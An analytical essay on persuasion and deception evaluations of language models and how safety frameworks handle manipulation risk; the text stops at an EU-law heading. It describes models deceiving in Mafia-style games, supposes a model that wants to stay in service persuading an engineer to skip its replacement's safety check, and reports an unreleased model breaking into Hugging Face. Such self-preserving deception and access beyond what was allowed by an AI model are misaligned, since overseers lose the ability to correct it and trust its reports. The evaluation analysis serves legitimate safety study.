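# What Persuasion and Deception Game Scores Say About Real Manipulation Threats

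## What are a persuasion game and a threat model?

Persuasion and deception games test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In each game, a model must talk another player into something or hide the truth from that player, and evaluators record how well it does. AI developers run these games before they release a model and publish the results as evidence about whether the model could help someone sway voters or defraud people, or could itself mislead officials and the engineers who build it. How much the results reveal about any of these kinds of manipulation is an open question.

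In OpenAI's MakeMeSay, one model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and must get a second model to say it without arousing suspicion. The second model plays a human and does not know it is in a game. The UK Government's *MakeMeSay* page, which documents a public version of the test, gives the main result as the share of games the first model wins. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a safety report from February 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against the older model GPT-4o.

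A chatbot saying "crate" harms nobody, so a win has to stand for some other event, and developers disagree about which. OpenAI files the game under "Social Engineering", the trade term for tricking people into handing over money, secrets or access. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lists it under harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The results xAI fears there are large-scale disinformation and damage to how a society forms its beliefs. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, and xAI concluded that the model's powers of persuasion pose no significant risk. The company had drawn much the same conclusion from a win rate of zero in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The research paper *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) calls what the game tests "covert verbal manipulation".

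A fraudster and a propagandist need different skills. The fraudster steers a single conversation towards a purpose the victim does not see, and MakeMeSay partly involves the same skill. The propagandist has to leave many people believing something false, but a MakeMeSay player can say "crate" without coming to believe anything. A single win rate is therefore unlikely to be equally good evidence about both.

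A *game task* is a test with fixed rules and a win condition in which a model must persuade or deceive another player. A *game score* is the numerical result, such as a win rate, a sum of money obtained, or a rating. The *target* is the person or model that the persuader tries to influence, and a *simulated target* is a language model that plays the part of the person. The version of MakeMeSay that developers report has only simulated targets.

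### Persuasion, manipulation, deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines *persuasion* as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It divides persuasion by how it works, following an earlier paper also led from Google DeepMind, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). *Rational persuasion* offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the target still accepts them after scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Deception* is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief.

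Suppose a bank wants a customer to move her savings into a new account. One adviser persuades her rationally by explaining the interest and fees and letting her take the papers home. Another tells her, truthfully, that the offer ends tonight, and keeps her on the phone until she is too flustered to compare it with other offers. He has manipulated her without saying anything false. If he had lied about the deadline, he would also have deceived her.

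Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from two related kinds of influence, coercion and nudging. Coercion forcibly narrows someone's choices, as when a man threatens to hurt the customer's son unless she transfers the money. Nudging changes how choices are presented, as when the bank's app ticks the box for a monthly transfer in advance but she can untick it.

These categories overlap. El-Sayed and colleagues exclude coercion from persuasion because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion, but they list threats among manipulative strategies and preset defaults among the ways AI systems persuade. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

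MakeMeSay is hard to place in this scheme. The game is almost entirely about concealment, since the first model must hide its aim. Many philosophers treat hiddenness as a mark of manipulation, though El-Sayed and colleagues note that some dispute this. But the second model has no reason to avoid the word "crate" and loses nothing by saying it, so the first model may not need to bypass the second's judgement to win. Harmless small talk about warehouses could be enough. The game plainly tests whether a model can hide a purpose while steering a conversation. Whether it tests manipulation in the fuller sense depends on what the model says along the way, which the win rate does not record.

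### Harm by process and harm by outcome

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. *Process harm* lies in the attempt to subvert the target's ability to think a decision through, which on this account is wrong even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* is any bad result of the changed belief or behaviour. It occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the target's interests.

Rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an adult who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, and who cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The child falls ill even though nobody's reasoning was impaired. Conversely, manipulation can occur without outcome harm, as when a customer sees through a frightening sales pitch and hangs up.

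Akbulut and colleagues measure the two harms with two quantities. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative techniques under given instructions. They compute it as the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. *Efficacy* is how much the target's beliefs or behaviour change as a result, compared with people who read about the same subject without talking to a model. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's public account of the work, describes efficacy as whether the AI changes minds and propensity as how often it tries manipulative tactics.

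It would be convenient if one number could do for both. In the study's conversations about public policy, however, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to use them and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal, with no significant difference in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. A model that manipulates more often does not necessarily get its way more often. (The researchers speak of "persuasive" efficacy for a related reason: when someone's mind changes after a conversation, honest arguments may have done some of the work.)

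A game score looks like pure efficacy, since it counts wins. In practice some propensity gets mixed in, because models can refuse to play. If evaluators count a refusal as a loss, then

game score = (share of games the model agrees to play) × (share of those games it wins).

A model that plays every game and wins 40% of them scores 40%. A model that refuses half the games and wins 80% of the rest gets the same score, but anyone who got past its refusals would have a far more capable manipulator.

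Refusals affect real scores. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran fifteen models through nine automated persuasion tests, including MakeMeSay. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every MakeMeSay game and so scored zero. In another test, which asks for a paragraph supporting a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

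A low score can therefore mean that a model is unable to manipulate or that it refuses to. Refusal is a less likely explanation for xAI's low scores than for most others, because the company tests for dangerous capabilities before it adds safeguards such as refusal training. It is still uncertain what MakeMeSay measures.

### The fields of a threat model

A *threat model* describes a specific path to harm, and it should be as exact as the description of the test. It covers who acts, whom they target, through what channel, what they are trying to achieve, over what period, how many people are affected and what damage results. It also needs a baseline, which is what the actor could have done without AI. "AI could be used for fraud" is not a threat model because it includes none of these details.

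In a bank impersonation scam, a fraud gang phones people, claims to be their bank's security team, warns them that thieves are emptying their accounts, and tells them to move their savings to a "safe" account that the gang controls. The table compares, field by field, a game of MakeMeSay with an invented case in which a gang uses a language model with a synthetic voice to make these calls.

| Field | The caller who poses as a bank | A game of MakeMeSay |
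|---|---|---|
| Actor | A fraud gang that directs a model | An evaluator who tells a model to play the manipulator |
| Target | Customers of one bank | A simulated target |
| Channel | Phone calls that display the bank's number | Text chat |
| Action sought | Transfer savings to the gang's account | Say a codeword |
| Duration | One call of half an hour, perhaps a second the next day | One conversation with a limit on its turns |
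| Number of people | 2,000 calls a day | None |
| Damage | £2,000 for each person who pays, besides the distress | None |
| Without AI | Five human callers who manage 200 calls a day | xAI lists no human result for comparison |

The last field matters more than it seems to. A model's *uplift* is the harm that an actor can do with the model beyond what the actor could do without it. Suppose one person in a hundred pays when the gang's own callers ring. Their 200 calls a day bring in two payments, or £4,000. If the model is half as convincing, one person in two hundred pays, but its 2,000 calls a day still bring in ten payments, or £20,000. The uplift is £16,000 a day, because the model makes ten times as many calls. A game score showing that the model loses to human con artists would be accurate but would not reflect this danger. Conversely, a model that wins more often than any human adds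 little if the gang can already reach everyone worth calling.

In the same document that reported the 72%, OpenAI acknowledged that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion risks also depend on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. The influence operations that OpenAI had detected on its own platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, neither of which can develop in a single chat about a codeword.

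### Who is the actor?

The gang's fraud is *misuse*, in which a person directs the model towards harm. The other possibility is *misalignment*, in which the model pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. Suppose a model that is helping an AI company test its replacement has come to favour staying in service, and it persuades an engineer to skip the check that would have shown the replacement to be safe. The actor is now the model, the channel is the company's own chat system, and the target may be a single engineer, so the "number of people" field hardly matters. The baseline also changes, from what the actor would have done without AI to what would have happened if the company had not given the model that job.

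xAI draws a similar line between "malicious use" and "loss of control", and it puts its tests of whether the model lies under pressure on the loss-of-control side. MakeMeSay goes under a third heading, for "dual-use" capabilities, meaning abilities that can serve good or bad ends. That is reasonable as far as it goes, because the skill of steering a conversation would serve a fraudster and a misaligned model equally well. Still, in MakeMeSay somebody instructs the model to manipulate. A win is evidence of what the model can do for a person who directs it, and says very little about whether the model would try anything of the kind unasked.

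The DeepMind study comes a little closer to addressing that question. King presents it as simulated misuse, but in one condition the researchers gave the model a covert goal, did not ask it to manipulate anyone and told it not to deceive. In that condition, 8.8% of replies contained a manipulative technique. This falls short of misalignment because people chose the goal, although the model chose how to pursue it.

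### Tests as proxies

A test is a proxy when it measures something observable in place of something more important that nobody can measure directly. It is a good proxy to the extent that its scores rise and fall with the harm it stands in for.

Akbulut and colleagues call both of their measures proxies. They count techniques as a proxy for process harm. For outcome harm, they measure changes in belief and small commitments, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, because researchers may not inflict real damage on the people they study. MakeMeSay is further removed from any harm, since its target is a model and the outcome it measures is whether that model says a particular word.

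If the persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared were all good proxies for one underlying ability to persuade, they should rank the fifteen models in roughly the same order. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.25 for all fifteen models and zero for the five most advanced.

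## What do the existing games measure?

The tests rank models so differently partly because they set different tasks. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared eight stable tests. The five that they class as rational persuasion ranked the models fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.56. The other three call for manipulation: MakeMeSay, a con-artist game called MakeMePay, and writing paragraphs in support of false claims. The average correlation among these three was 0.03. Eight tests are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, a model's rank in one manipulation game barely predicts its rank in another, and anyone reading a score needs to know what task the model was given.

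Developers have nonetheless published such results together under the heading of persuasion since at least 2024, when Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so. The tests fall roughly into three groups. In some, the model must get the target to do one small thing, such as say a word or hand over money. In others, it must change the target's opinion. In the rest, it plays a character with a secret and has to stop the other players from finding out.

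### Getting a word or a payment

A game of MakeMeSay lasts up to 30 turns. The manipulator loses if the target never says the codeword or if the target works out what it is, and the manipulator breaks the rules by saying the word first. The UK Government's version has word lists that range from easy to very hard, because common words are easier to draw out than rare ones. Whoever runs the test also chooses which models play the target and the judge.

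The win rate does not show how a model fails. In a trial of 20 games recorded on the same page, GPT-4o won seven. In six it never got the target to say the codeword, in three the target realised what was going on, and in four GPT-4o broke the rules by saying the codeword itself. A model that learned to avoid the word might win some of those four games without being any more persuasive.

MakeMeSay scores also seem to depend heavily on the game's settings. In OpenAI's runs, with 1,600 games for each model, GPT-4o scored 30% and its successor o1 scored 40%. TakeoverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a website that tracks the game, lists the smaller GPT-4o mini at 50%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a 2024 model with only three billion parameters, at 25%. xAI reported 8% for Grok 4.20 in 2026. Grok 4.20 is unlikely to be worse than Llama 3.2 3B at steering a conversation, so different codewords, opponents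 or judges probably explain its lower score. Without those details, a MakeMeSay score is nearly impossible to interpret.

In MakeMePay, also from OpenAI, the model plays a con artist who must talk a simulated target into giving it money. The version that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran allows up to ten rounds of conversation, and its score is the average donation over 250 attempts, on a scale from $0 to $100. That average is the product of two quantities:

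average donation = (share of targets who pay) × (average payment among those who pay).

A model that gets $1 from every target scores the same as one that gets $100 from one target in a hundred, although victims and police would regard these as very different frauds.

The target in MakeMePay has no use for the money, so it loses nothing by giving it away. Refusals also distort the ranking, because Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B declined nearly every conversation. Across the fifteen models, MakeMePay scores were essentially uncorrelated with general capability (−0.04), which the researchers measured with a knowledge test and an instruction-following test. The correlation for MakeMeSay was 0.58.

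People describe both games as tests of manipulation, which is open to objection because no person is manipulated. MakeMeSay measures how easily one language model can sway another, but the UK Government's page calls it a test of a model's ability to write "persuasive or manipulative text", which most readers will take to mean text that manipulates human beings.

The same sentence on the page does describe the other player as an AI system simulating a human. TakeoverBench also concedes that persuading models may be qualitatively different from persuading people. It gives OpenAI's adoption of MakeMeSay as the main reason for choosing the game and urges researchers to test new models on humans. This is a fair defence against a charge of misleading labelling, but it is not evidence that a model that beats other models would also beat people.

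In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran MakeMePay with people as the targets. It was one of three trials testing whether a short tutorial on how language models work makes people harder to persuade. American adults talked for six to ten turns with a persuader built on GPT-4o, which adapted its messages to their demographic details, and then decided whether to pay and how much, up to $100. Among those who had not taken the tutorial, 32.4% agreed to pay, and the payers gave $60.82 on average. The researchers compared the 32.4% with a success rate of up to 57% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o with a simulated target.

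So simulated targets may be softer than human ones, which is how Fan and colleagues read the gap. The comparison is a rough one, however. Their control group had 133 people spread over three scenarios, so the 32.4% comes from a few dozen. Those people had just watched a video about the history of AI, after which the control group's trust in AI fell. And no money changed hands: the researchers told participants that the payments were simulated and asked them to act as if they were real. People are probably freer with imaginary dollars than with their own, in which case the true rate would be lower still. On the other hand, the persuader had no particular cause to plead, and a competent fraudster would arrive with a better story. (One participant who did pay explained that the model had promised a refund if things didn't work out.)

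### Changing a mind

In other tests, which involve no codeword or payment, the evaluator asks the target for its opinion, lets the model argue with the target, and then asks again. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives results for ten recent models on a test of this kind called attitude reversal. Success rates ranged from 82.2% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

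Every persuader faced the same language model playing a voter, so those figures are less alarming than they would be if people had been persuaded. The bar for success was also low. Liu and colleagues define persuasion and manipulation in terms of significant shifts in opinion, but they count even a slight movement towards the persuader's side as a success.

The two models rank differently by the average size of the shift. Doubao moved the voter by 3.64 points on average and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max by 3.25, yet Qwen3-Max succeeded in 95.5% of its conversations and Doubao in only 82.2%. Doubao's results varied much more between conversations, with some large shifts and more failures. A campaign that needs to move many people slightly would do better with Qwen3-Max, while someone trying to convert a few people completely might prefer Doubao.

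The same ten models also took a voting test, in which they tried to change the decisions of other models. Success rates ranged from 65.3% to 94.4%, and the ranking was quite different from the one for attitude reversal. Doubao rose from last to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from joint first to seventh. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.1, even though one report presents both as measures of the same risk.

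How far a target's opinion moves also depends on the target. Liu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models to resist persuasion, using records of how people with various personalities resist it. Eight persuaders tried to change each model's mind before and after the training. The smaller model's average shift fell from 3.56 points to 1.34, although the persuaders were just as skilled as before. Liu and colleagues attribute the original weakness to chatbot training, which rewards models for pleasing the user and leaves them too ready to agree. That explanation is plausible, but it complicates another of the report's conclusions, that newer models have become much more persuasive, because a success rate above 90% may be due as much to an agreeable target as to a skilled persuader.

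The target's personality affects scores even when the underlying model stays the same. In one of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, a model has five rounds to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. The target fills in a questionnaire about its intentions after the first and last rounds. The test uses two personas, and models that did well with one tended to do worse with the other (correlation −0.30). Averaging over the two gives a stable score, but that score doesn't show how well a model persuades either persona.

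Another test in their set has four rounds of argument about a subjective claim, after which the target reports how far its stance has moved. Models ranked in almost the same order on this test as in general capability, with a correlation of 0.90. Some correlation is natural because good arguments require knowledge and clear writing, but an evaluator who already had the capability scores would learn little from this test. In both tests, the target only has to report a new opinion or intention, not act on it.

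Attempts at persuasion can also backfire on human targets, making them more attached to their original view, which rarely happens with model targets. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which language models argued with people about nine controversial topics, and the weaker persuaders often caused backfires. With the model voter, backfires were rare for every persuader.

### Lying about a hidden role

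Mafia, also known as Werewolf, is a party game in which a few players secretly belong to a gang. Each night the gang kills a player. Each day the survivors discuss what happened and vote to remove a suspect. The gang wins once it makes up half the remaining players, and the others win if they vote out every gang member first.

When language models play, the target is in almost the opposite position from the target in MakeMeSay. All the players know the rules, so they know that somebody is lying, and they lose if they believe the wrong person. Most victims of deception outside games aren't warned that somebody is lying.

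Win rates in these games are a poor measure of how well a player lies. A gang member can win with clumsy lies if the others are gullible, or lose with excellent ones because another player has proof. Dementaviciute and colleagues left social deduction games out of their comparison because the results depend on which other models are playing. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the quality of the lying from the result.

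Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, cut the game down until a formula could describe it. Their Mini-Mafia has four players: one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then hold two rounds of discussion and vote. The detective wants to expose the mafioso, the mafioso denies everything, and the remaining villager has to decide which of them to believe. The formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, p, is

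logit(p) = v × (m − d).

The left side, logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is zero when the mafioso has an even chance and rises as that chance improves. On the right, m is the mafioso's skill at deception, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between those two skills.

In effect, v measures how closely the villager follows whichever player makes the stronger case, although Costa and Vicente describe it as the villager's ability to detect lies. If the mafioso is half a point better than the detective, the mafioso wins about 62% of the time when v is 1 and about 73% when v is 2, so the villager with the higher v is fooled more often. If the detective is half a point better, the mafioso's chances are about 38% and 27%, so a higher v helps the villager only when the stronger player is honest.

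Costa and Vicente estimated the three quantities for ten models from 14,000 games. They repeatedly fitted the formula to four fifths of the line-ups and predicted the results of the rest. The squared error was 76.6% smaller than if they had always guessed 50%. The fit was worst where the formula made the mafioso a strong favourite. In every line-up, one model played at least two of the three roles, so the experiment did not test the predictions for games among three different models.

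A liar's win rate in these games depends heavily on the other players. As the villager, xAI's Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In one game, the detective twice told Claude Sonnet 4 that it had investigated the mafioso and knew the truth. Claude replied that it was inclined to believe this, then voted against the detective. If we counted only wins, we would attribute that result to the mafioso's skill. As the detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games. Detectives also did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last.

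*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version of the game, with two werewolves among eight players, and examines individual statements. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, what kind of deception it was, from leaving something out to making something up. The other players separately record whether they think it was deceptive. In principle, this separately measures how often a model lies and how often it gets caught, regardless of who wins.

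The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. Much of the werewolves' success may be due to poor detection. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time, and they missed about half of the deceptive statements. But by the speakers' own account, 69.4% of all statements were deceptive, so a player who flagged everything would have been right nearly as often and caught every deceptive statement.

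The measure of lying itself is less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues report in their summary that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but in their breakdown by role, werewolves labelled 56 of 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. The breakdown covers 324 statements, about ten games' worth at the stated average of 32.4 a game, although its caption refers to 100 runs. Ordinary villagers also labelled 71% of their own statements as deceptive, which the paper attributes to villagers admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. If so, the labels capture much ordinary reticence as well as lies. The 31% figure also needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

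Neither project compared models with people. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) did, in *Hidden in Plain Text*, using transcripts of 35 ten-player Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o and 28 games among people recruited online. They removed the role information and asked another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to name the two mafia members. A lower success rate presumably means the mafia lied better. GPT-4 Turbo correctly named at least one member in 52.27% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.62% of the human ones. It named both in 8.09% and 12.64%, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive more effectively than people do in this setting.

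The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The 52.27% comes from 111 transcripts, but these were made by cutting off the same 35 games after the first, second, third or fourth day. The 87 human transcripts were made the same way from 28 games. Even if every transcript were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about seven percentage points, slightly more than the difference itself. On the fourth day the order also reversed, and the detector did better on GPT-4o (78%) than on people (62.5%), though only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games lasted that long.

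The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and the human players' averaged six. Multiplying by the number of messages gives roughly 29,500 words for a typical GPT-4o game and 430 for a human one. The length of the GPT-4o transcripts may make it harder for a detector to identify the mafia, regardless of how well they lie.

Treating everything the mafia say as a lie, as Kao and colleagues do, is also a problem. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 150 Werewolf games in Chinese, points out that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be honestly mistaken. The study compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, because players with special roles have different things to talk about. From a single remark, five judge models correctly identified the speaker's side 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared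 with 50% for guessing. Cui and colleagues regard this as evidence of how wolves talk, but do not call it lie detection. One reason for caution is that wolves scored higher on the study's measure of emotional language almost entirely because of one common word meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence".

Checking what players say against what happened would avoid some of this confusion. For *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a similar game on a map, with software that logs every player's movements. They had a model extract claims from the discussion, such as "I was in the kitchen" or "I saw her leave", and compared each with the log. Over 270 games, even the most accurate of three leading models got 15.1% of its checkable claims about location wrong. Of all accusations, 11.5% were based on neither what the accuser had seen nor earlier testimony in the same meeting. Innocent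 players can make these errors too, so a false statement in a game may be a lie or a mistake.

To establish deception, an evaluator has to know what the speaker intended, whether the claim was false, and whether anyone believed it. A win rate alone establishes none of these. WOLF records what the speaker intended, though unreliably, and what the other players suspected. Yuan and colleagues can establish whether a claim was false. Mini-Mafia measures belief, but only through one final vote.

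### The games side by side

What the target gives up by yielding may also affect what a test measures. When Dementaviciute and colleagues grouped their tests by the target's stake, tests in the same group correlated at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.13 for tests in different groups. But they tried eighteen groupings on only eight tests, and the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. Grouping by stake also overlaps heavily with the division between rational persuasion and manipulation. In the table, "stakes" means what the target itself can lose.

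| Game | Target | Act elicited | Stakes | Length | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMeSay | Model simulating a human | Say a codeword without noticing | None | Up to 30 turns | 1 |
| MakeMePay | Simulated target | Donate $0 to $100 | Imaginary money | Up to 10 rounds | 1 |
| MakeMePay as Fan and colleagues ran it | Adult volunteer | Agree to pay up to $100 | Imaginary money | 6 to 10 turns | 1 |
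| Attitude reversal | Model playing a voter | Report a changed opinion | None | One dialogue | 1 |
| Mini-Mafia | Model playing a villager | Vote against the detective | The game | Two rounds of discussion and a vote | 1 |
| WOLF | Models playing villagers, seer and doctor | Trust a werewolf and vote for someone else | The game | About 16 debate turns over three or four nights | 6 |
| Mafia as Kao and colleagues ran it | Fellow players; for the score, a detector model | A wrong guess about who is in the mafia | The game for the players, nothing for the detector | Two to four game days | 8 players at most, 1 detector |

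## Which manipulation harms do safety frameworks and laws name?

A game score can serve as a warning only if someone has specified the harm in question. Developers do this in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Google treats manipulation as a potentially severe risk, while OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. European Union law has one rule on manipulation that can apply to harm to a single person and another that covers harm to whole societies.

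### Google's harmful manipulation level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to Google DeepMind's models. It centres on "critical capability levels", which describe abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the acceleration of AI research, and harmful manipulation.

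Under Google's framework, a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" as people interact with it. The change must occur in an identified high-stakes context and be reasonably expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale. Each of these phrases affects what counts, but Google defines hardly any of them.

The level concerns what a model can do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. Google tries to bring out a model's full ability by giving it extra tools and computing power, since someone determined to misuse it might do the same. A zero like Claude Fable 5.1's in MakeMeSay, which came entirely from refusals, would therefore not be evidence that a model was below the level.

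"Systematically" presumably means reliably, across many people or attempts, and "substantially" means by a large amount. A model must meet both criteria. In the attitude reversal test, Qwen3-Max moved the simulated voter more often and Doubao moved it further, so each did better on one criterion. Google gives no figure for either, so two evaluators could agree on a model's results and still disagree about whether it had reached the level.

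The phrase "beliefs and behavior" also seems to require a change in both. A successful bank impersonation scam changes both, since the victim believes that her savings are in danger and then moves them. The games tend to record only one of the two, such as a stated opinion in attitude reversal or the use of a particular word in MakeMeSay.

A context counts only if someone has identified it, and the framework doesn't list any. If elections were identified but personal banking was not, a model could excel at fraud without reaching the level. DeepMind's own experiments included conversations about public policy, which is a clue to the contexts the company has in mind.

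The phrase about interactions with the model can cover influence that builds up over weeks of conversation, which none of the games measures. It also seems to require that the target talks to the model. On a literal reading, the level would therefore exclude a propagandist who has a model write 10,000 false news articles for readers who never talk to it, although Google describes the wider category simply as misuse of manipulative models that could reasonably cause large-scale harm.

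In a footnote, Google defines the additional harm as harm beyond a baseline without generative AI, which is close to what uplift means. Because this baseline stays the same as models improve, a new model that is barely more manipulative than last year's can still reach the level. The harm is also "expected" harm, meaning damage weighted by its probability, so a 1% chance of £10 billion in damage counts as £100 million. Google does not say how much harm would count as severe.

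When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a level, it may also compare the model with other public models, because if those are equally capable and poorly protected, one more adds little risk. That is true of any single release, but if every developer reasons this way, they can all release manipulative models, and the total harm may still be severe.

Google labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. The company recommends the same protection against theft for models that reach this level as for those that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against stronger protection because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. For weapons, Google also tracks a lower level of ability that could cause significant but not severe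 harm. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that made ordinary fraud moderately worse might never trigger a response.

The manipulation level also covers only misuse. A model that deceived Google's engineers without being instructed to would fall under a separate level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches that level when Google can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

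### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tied a model's release to its risk ratings, and persuasion was one of the rated risks. OpenAI announced a rethink in the GPT-4.5 system card and removed persuasion two months later. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion instead through rules for how its models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

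Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path by which the capability could cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
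- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but never states which criterion they fail. The same sentence refers to its definition of severe harm, which hints at the third criterion. The assessment of each criterion here is therefore an inference, and OpenAI might disagree with it.

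Persuasion could plausibly cause severe harm. If a campaign during an epidemic persuaded enough people to refuse a vaccine, thousands could die. The criterion requires only that persuasion could lead to such harm, not that anyone is likely to use it that way.

Measurability is a much bigger problem, since the rankings of models from the manipulation games that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared hardly agree. But this is a failure of the current tests, and the criterion also covers tests that OpenAI could build. Trials with human participants, like those that Akbulut and colleagues ran, already measure something closer to real harm.

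Whether persuasion is severe enough depends on the threat model. The hypothetical fraud gang that phones bank customers gains £16,000 a day from its language model, or nearly £6 million (about $8 million) a year. It would take more than 12,000 such gangs to do even $100 billion of damage in a year. Political influence is harder to measure because a rigged public debate or a wrongly decided election has no obvious value in deaths or dollars. It may therefore not count as severe enough, even if it is among the worst things manipulation could do to a country.

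An old harm counts as net new if AI makes it possible at a new scale, for a new actor or at a lower cost. Persuasion can therefore qualify, even though propaganda and confidence tricks are ancient. The gang's tenfold increase in calls, for example, is a change in scale.

Mass persuasion seems to meet the last criterion least well. Opinions usually take time to shift, and in the meantime journalists can publish corrections and platforms can close accounts. Google makes a similar point about slow harm and social defences. But stolen savings can leave the country within minutes, and a country can't easily rerun an election once the winner has taken office.

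Mass political influence is most likely to fail the criteria for severity and for immediate or irremediable harm, and measurability is a problem for every kind of persuasion. But a category needs only one threat model that meets all five criteria. An adviser who manipulates a head of government into starting a war could cause severe, irreversible harm in an afternoon. If a model could do this and no human adviser with 2021 tools could do it at the same cost, the remaining obstacle would be measurement, which is a reason to develop better tests before dropping the category.

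OpenAI's defence is that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It points to its work with C2PA, a body that sets standards for recording where digital media come from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. These measures could help people recognise a forged video, but they do little for someone who knows she is talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing. OpenAI also investigates misuse, but it can't watch what people do with GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model that anyone can run on their own computers.

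The defence is stronger as an argument against using games as a safety check. Nobody can observe an influence operation before it exists, and a MakeMeSay win rate is a poor substitute for observing one. Monitoring real use would at least show whom an operator approaches and how often. But a persuasion result can no longer delay a release under OpenAI's framework, which requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach a high level in a tracked category, because persuasion is no longer a tracked category.

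Some manipulation is still covered under other names. OpenAI has "research categories" for risks that it studies but does not yet track. One of them, "Long-range Autonomy", concerns a model that carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". A gang that directs a model to phone pensioners falls outside this category because people are directing the model and the social engineering is not a step in a larger attack.

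Another research category, "Undermining Safeguards", covers a model that deceives people to get around the controls on it. OpenAI has since added a related danger to its work on AI self-improvement, which it does track. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model could "give researchers misleading accounts of experiments" and so corrupt the research that later decisions depend on.

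OpenAI could still restore persuasion as a category. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. The immediate reasons were that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks and that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, covers the same three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

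### Two thresholds in EU law

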